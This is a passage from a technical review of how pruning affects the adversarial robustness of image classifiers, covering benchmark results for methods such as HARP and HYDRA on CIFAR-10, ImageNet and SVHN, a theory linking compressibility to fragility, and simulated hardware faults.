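The curves may cross because of the training rather than the pruning. The three methods used different recipes for adversarial training, and some recipes sacrifice clean accuracy for robustness, as TRADES does when its penalty has a larger weight. Plotting each dense model's curve beside those of its pruned versions would show whether the curves already crossed before pruning. It would also show at which budgets pruning lowers accuracy the most, which a comparison at 8/255 alone can't show.

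## How much robust accuracy survives

The best method in the AutoAttack benchmark keeps more than nine tenths of a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 99% of the weights. On ImageNet, none of the methods tested keeps even half at that sparsity. Results also depend heavily on the training recipe, so the same method can look good in one paper and mediocre in another.

### The benchmark on CIFAR-10

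The table shows the robust accuracy Piras and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255, after pruning individual weights. The share kept is the robust accuracy at 99% sparsity divided by the dense model's.

| Method | ResNet-18: dense | ResNet-18: 90 / 95 / 99% sparsity | Share kept at 99% | VGG-16: dense | VGG-16: 90 / 95 / 99% sparsity | Share kept at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
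| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4 / 45.7 / 45.5% | 92% | 45.1% | 42.8 / 41.2 / 42.0% | 93% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.5 / 46.1 / 42.0% | – | – | 44.0 / 44.5 / 40.5% | – |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3 / 42.5 / 38.8% | 83% | 42.8% | 43.8 / 42.6 / 35.6% | 83% |
| ADMM | 44.4% | 43.7 / 42.6 / 37.2% | 84% | 41.6% | 39.9 / 38.4 / 31.3% | 75% |
| RobustBird | – | 43.4 / 44.6 / 37.1% | – | – | 41.6 / 41.8 / 37.5% | – |
| TwinRep | – | 42.9 / 41.5 / 36.1% | – | – | 41.8 / 40.8 / 38.5% | – |
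| Lottery ticket | – | 41.3 / 39.3 / 31.4% | – | – | 39.3 / 38.3 / 31.2% | – |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1 / 39.0 / 29.3% | 67% | 40.3% | 39.8 / 38.1 / 25.9% | 64% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4 / 41.3 / 29.0% | 59% | 45.1% | 30.5 / 26.4 / 15.4% | 34% |
| Scratch tickets | – | 14.3 / 16.8 / 15.2% | – | – | 27.0 / 23.9 / 14.8% | – |

The methods without a dense figure choose their masks before or during training, so they have no fully trained dense model to compare with. The lottery-ticket method, for example, trains briefly against a one-step attack, prunes, resets the surviving weights to their initial values and then trains them against PGD. The scratch-ticket method does not train the weights.

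Averaged over the ten methods and two networks, robust accuracy fell by 1.1 points between 90% and 95% sparsity, a step that halves the remaining weights. It fell by 6.1 points between 95% and 99%, or about 2.6 points per halving, so the later deletions do more damage. Small differences in the table mean little, because the benchmark gives no measure of spread and robust accuracy rose between 90% and 95% sparsity in five of the 20 cases.

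HARP's ResNet-18, however, was 4 points less robust than the dense model at 90% sparsity, and the gap was no larger at 99%, with a tenth as many weights. If a shortage of weights had caused the gap, it should have widened. Clean accuracy also rose, from 81.3% in the dense model to about 83% at all three sparsities, so fine-tuning may have traded some robustness for clean accuracy.

### Final accuracy and share kept

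For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, ranking the five methods by the share of robust accuracy they kept nearly reverses their ranking by final accuracy. ADMM kept the largest share, 98%, followed by MAD with 94%, while HYDRA, HARP and PwoA each kept about 92%. HARP and PwoA had the highest final accuracy, and MAD had the lowest.

A pruned model's robust accuracy is the dense model's robust accuracy times the share kept. For the same architecture, the dense models ranged from 43.5% to 49.5% because each method used its own recipe for adversarial training. A high share is easier to reach from a weak dense model, since fine-tuning can make up for what the first round of training missed. HYDRA's VGG-16 at 90% sparsity even kept 102% of its dense model's robust accuracy.

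Someone choosing a network should look at its final accuracy. The share retained is more useful for judging the pruning itself, but only between methods that start from the same dense model, as HARP and PwoA do here. On ResNet-18 they were level at 90% sparsity and more than 16 points apart at 99%. FlyingBird has no dense model of its own, so its share depends on which one we compare it with. Its 42.0% accuracy at 99% sparsity is 85% of the accuracy of HARP's dense ResNet-18 but 97% of MAD's.

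The share of robust accuracy kept also overstates how well very weak networks do. A network that gives every image the same label has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, because no attack can change its answer. PwoA's VGG-16 at 99% sparsity kept 34% of the dense model's robust accuracy, but only 15% of the part above that 10%.

### The same method in two papers

For the S2AP experiments, Piras and colleagues reran three of these methods with the TRADES loss throughout. The table compares their results without S2AP to the benchmark's, all on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

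| Method, network and sparsity | Benchmark | S2AP experiments |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, ResNet-18, 90% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| HYDRA, ResNet-18, 99% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| HARP, ResNet-18, 99% | 45.5% | 42.2% |
| HARP, VGG-16, 95% | 41.2% | 44.7% |
| Scratch tickets, ResNet-18, 90% | 14.3% | 34.4% |
| Scratch tickets, VGG-16, 90% | 27.0% | 13.2% |

With the second recipe, HYDRA's ResNet-18 was 3.4 points better at 90% sparsity but 2.7 points worse at 99%, so no fixed correction can adjust for the recipe. Results can also differ when the dense model is the same. HARP's dense VGG-16 had 80.18% clean and 45.09% robust accuracy in both papers, so it was presumably the same network. Yet at 95% sparsity, HARP kept 91% of the dense network's robust accuracy in the benchmark and 99% in the later experiments.

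The scratch-ticket results differ most. The benchmark scored about 15 points below the published results, but the later run on ResNet-18 scored 20 points above the benchmark, so the original claim may have been right for that network. The later run did much worse on VGG-16.

In the S2AP experiments, pruning also harmed robustness more than ordinary accuracy. As HARP raised sparsity from 80% to 99%, the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 48.9% to 42.2% (AutoAttack, 8/255, CIFAR-10), a relative loss of 14%. When the same method pruned a normally trained ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 92.3%, a relative loss of 3%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and similar damage, fell by 6%. For HYDRA, the corresponding losses were 24%, 5% and 9%. Pruning may have less effect on accuracy under natural damage because that damage isn't chosen to exploit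 the network's weaknesses.

### ImageNet

In Sehwag's 2020 experiments, HYDRA lowered the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 32.0% to 13.0% at 99% sparsity (PGD, 4/255, ImageNet), so the network kept 41%. Piras and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with AutoAttack:

| Sparsity | HARP: clean accuracy | HARP: robust accuracy | HYDRA: clean accuracy | HYDRA: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3% | 36.8% | 60.3% | 36.8% |
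| 80% | 61.5% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 29.7% |
| 90% | 54.9% | 24.1% | 48.1% | 20.1% |
| 95% | 40.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 16.4% |
| 99% | 28.7% | 12.9% | 26.1% | 11.4% |

The perturbation budget was probably 4/255 rather than the stated 8/255, because HARP's figures at 90% and 99% sparsity are only two to three points below those Zhao and Wressnegger measured with PGD at 4/255. The benchmark's own ImageNet figures are mostly within two points of these.

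HARP kept 90% of the dense model's robust accuracy at 80% sparsity but only 35% at 99%. Most of the loss at 99% occurred because accuracy on unmodified images fell by more than half. Of the images the pruned network classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 45% correctly under attack, compared with 61% for the dense model. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, ResNet-18's accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly after pruning with HARP.

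A given sparsity limits a network much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity, an ImageNet ResNet-50 keeps about 256,000 of its roughly 25.6 million weights, while a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 keeps about 112,000. The ImageNet network has a little over twice as many weights to distinguish a hundred times as many classes, in larger images. CIFAR-10 networks also deteriorate when they get small enough. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests (AutoAttack, 8/255), HARP's VGG-16 lost no robust accuracy at 99% sparsity but kept 76% of it at 99.9%.

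Short training may account for some of the loss on ImageNet. The S2AP experiments there used 10 epochs of mask search and 25 of fine-tuning, with a fast form of adversarial training, compared with 20 and 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Longer fine-tuning at 99% sparsity would show how much of the lost accuracy the pruned network could recover.

### Pruned networks that beat their dense versions

On SVHN, pruning sometimes appears to improve robustness. The benchmark by Piras and colleagues includes 23 SVHN networks that were pruned by removing individual weights and have a known dense baseline. Six of them were more robust than their dense baseline under AutoAttack at 8/255. Four of the gains were smaller than one point. The other two came from pruning ResNet-18 with HARP, which raised robust accuracy from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity and to 46.0% at 95%. Using HARP to remove whole filters from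 this ResNet-18 also raised its robust accuracy, by 3 to 5 points.

Even the larger gains could be noise. In the benchmark, HARP gained 3.9 points when pruning ResNet-18 to 95% sparsity. In the later S2AP experiments, it started from a dense ResNet-18 with the same clean and robust accuracy but lost 3.9 points, scoring 38.2%. With VGG-16 at the same sparsity, HARP lost half a point in the benchmark but gained 3.5 points in the S2AP experiments.

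Overfitting is a more interesting explanation, and the masks tested before fine-tuning support it. In the S2AP experiments, the ResNet-18 that HARP pruned to 90% sparsity had a robust accuracy of 49.0% before fine-tuning, 7 points above the dense model. Fine-tuning lowered it to 40.1%. The wide residual network followed the same pattern across the four sparsities, with HARP's masks giving 41.7% to 45.9% before fine-tuning, close to or above the dense model's 42.4%, but only 30.1% to 36.7% afterwards. All figures are under AutoAttack at 8/255.

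These drops of 7 to 13 points are far larger than the reported standard deviations. We would expect them if the dense network had already learned details of the training images that don't help on new ones, and if pruning removed some of those details and the network relearned them during fine-tuning. Robust accuracy on the training images would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report it. In any case, beating an overfitted dense model with a pruned one doesn't show that sparsity is better than stopping the dense training earlier.

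### Which images the network loses

Accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual predictions change. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 to 95% sparsity with ADMM, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 79.5%. But after pruning, 4.5% of the test images went from correctly to incorrectly classified, and 4.6% went from incorrectly to correctly classified.

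Most images that a network loses were already close to the dense model's decision boundary. The probability (AUC) that a lost image was closer to the boundary than a retained one was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network.

Distance is a weaker guide to which errors pruning corrects. The probability that a corrected image was closer to the boundary than one that both networks got wrong was only 0.64 to 0.80. This may be because, for images that the dense model misclassified, distance was measured to the nearest change of prediction, which may be a change to another wrong class.

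These results concern mistakes on unmodified images. Pruning probably has a similar effect under attack, but on different images. Suppose an attacker has to change one image by 9/255 and another by 15/255 to fool the dense model. If pruning brings the decision boundary 2/255 closer to both, an attacker limited to 8/255 can fool the pruned model on the first image but not the second. Images just beyond the attack budget would therefore be most at risk, although the study didn't test this.

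Piras and colleagues suggest weighting training images by their distance to the decision boundary, so that fine-tuning concentrates on the vulnerable ones. They also mention earlier research on ordinary pruning, which found that the images a network stopped classifying correctly were mostly rare or atypical. Pruning can therefore harm groups that are scarce in the data more than the average accuracy suggests.

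### A theory of why compressible networks are fragile

In 2025, Barsbey and colleagues proposed how compression could reduce robustness. They call a layer compressible if a few of its neurons, or a few directions in its weight matrix, account for most of its total size. Such a layer is easy to prune or replace with a smaller matrix, but it also strongly amplifies inputs along those few directions, which an attacker can exploit.

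The version for directions is the simpler one. A matrix W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The largest is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of their squares, measures the overall size of the matrix. If the k largest singular values make up all but a fraction r of the sum of all h of them, then

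$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h r^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F\ \le\ \|W\|_2\ \le\ \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\;\|W\|_F$$

where β is the relative gap between the largest and the k-th largest singular value. For a fixed overall size, both limits rise as k falls.

For example, a matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and one with 1.9, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.36 both have a Frobenius norm of about 2. The second is more compressible, but it can stretch an attacker's change by a factor of 1.9 instead of 1. With k = 1, the upper limit on the second matrix's largest singular value is 2.55. The Frobenius norm already gives a tighter limit of 2, since no singular value can exceed it. The lower limit, which appears only in the paper's appendix, is the better argument because it proves that a sufficiently compressible layer must have a sensitive direction.

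To cover the whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the upper limits for all the layers and correct for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class problem with the logistic loss, they prove that

$$\text{loss under attack}\ \le\ \text{clean loss}+\delta\,\hat L\,\|C\|$$

where δ is the attack budget, L̂ is the combined limit and C holds the weights of the final layer. This is only an upper limit on the damage, so it does not prove that compressible networks are less robust. In small MNIST networks, though, the limit had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual gap between the two losses, while being about ten times too large.

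This result is compatible with the theorem by Pedley's team, in which deleting weights can only lower a similar product of norms, because the two theorems hold different things fixed. Pedley's team compares a layer before and after deletion, with the surviving weights unchanged. Barsbey's theorem compares layers of equal overall size, so a layer with fewer important directions has to stretch more along each. Fine-tuning lets the surviving weights grow, which can move a pruned network from the conditions of Pedley's theorem towards those of Barsbey's.

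Barsbey's experiments test the prediction by training networks with penalties that make them compressible. In one, they fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. Weak penalties had little effect. The strongest lowered robust accuracy from 38.3% to 11.1% (Auto-PGD, presumably at 2/255), while clean accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 82.9%. An adversarially trained ResNet-18, attacked at 8/255, was also less robust when made compressible. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool the network on many images. Making all the weights larger lowered ordinary robustness but did not make networks more vulnerable to universal examples.

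Among adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the compressible one lost less accuracy than the ordinary one at high filter-pruning ratios, but it never reached the accuracy of the unpruned ordinary network. Limiting size differences among the largest filters during training helped, as did pruning each layer according to its compressibility.

The theory explains little of the loss in the benchmark table, because the methods there remove single weights. For attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount, the neuron version of the bound falls when each neuron has fewer but larger weights. A neuron with four weights of 0.5 has the same Euclidean length as a neuron with one weight of 1, but an attacker who can move every input by δ can change the first neuron's output by 2δ and the second's by only δ. In an MNIST experiment, a penalty on the absolute size of single weights offset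 the harm from concentrating a layer in few neurons. The theory is therefore more relevant to filter pruning. Barsbey and colleagues report that HARP and SR-GKP both keep the norms of the layers down, which may partly explain how some filter-pruned networks stay robust.

### When the remaining weights fail

Hardware faults can also remove weights from a pruned network once it is on a chip. Dangarikar and Merkel simulated stuck-at-zero faults, which permanently set a weight to zero, in their small MNIST network. After pruning the network by magnitude and retraining it, they set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero at random, without further training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy over five runs, under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3.

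| Sparsity before faults | No faults | 40% of remaining weights fail | 80% of remaining weights fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2 ± 0.9% | 60.5 ± 29.5% | 11.3 ± 0.2% |
| 20% | 92.3 ± 1.5% | 71.1 ± 10.6% | 11.9 ± 1.1% |
| 40% | 91.3 ± 1.3% | 81.1 ± 4.7% | 12.5 ± 2.0% |
| 60% | 92.3 ± 1.3% | 79.0 ± 7.4% | 11.4 ± 0.1% |
| 80% | 89.6 ± 1.3% | 54.8 ± 17.8% | 11.8 ± 1.5% |

Pruning 80% of the weights and then retraining barely affected robust accuracy, but losing 80% at random without retraining reduced it to chance level. Because the two cases differ both in which weights were lost and in whether the rest were retrained, the experiment can't show which difference matters more.

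Dangarikar and Merkel expected pruned networks to be more sensitive to faults, since each remaining weight should matter more, but they found no clear sign of this. At a 40% fault rate, moderately pruned networks had the highest averages, but the results varied widely. The network at 40% sparsity led the dense one by 21 points, which is only about one and a half standard errors. Results evidently depend heavily on which weights fail. The first layer has just 288 weights, and research they cite found early layers to be the most fragile.

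Adversarial training seemed to make the network more sensitive to faults. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of a normally trained network, with a noticeable gap beyond 20% faults. The study didn't include faults that fix a weight at one instead of zero. These could be worse for pruned networks because they might switch deleted connections back on.
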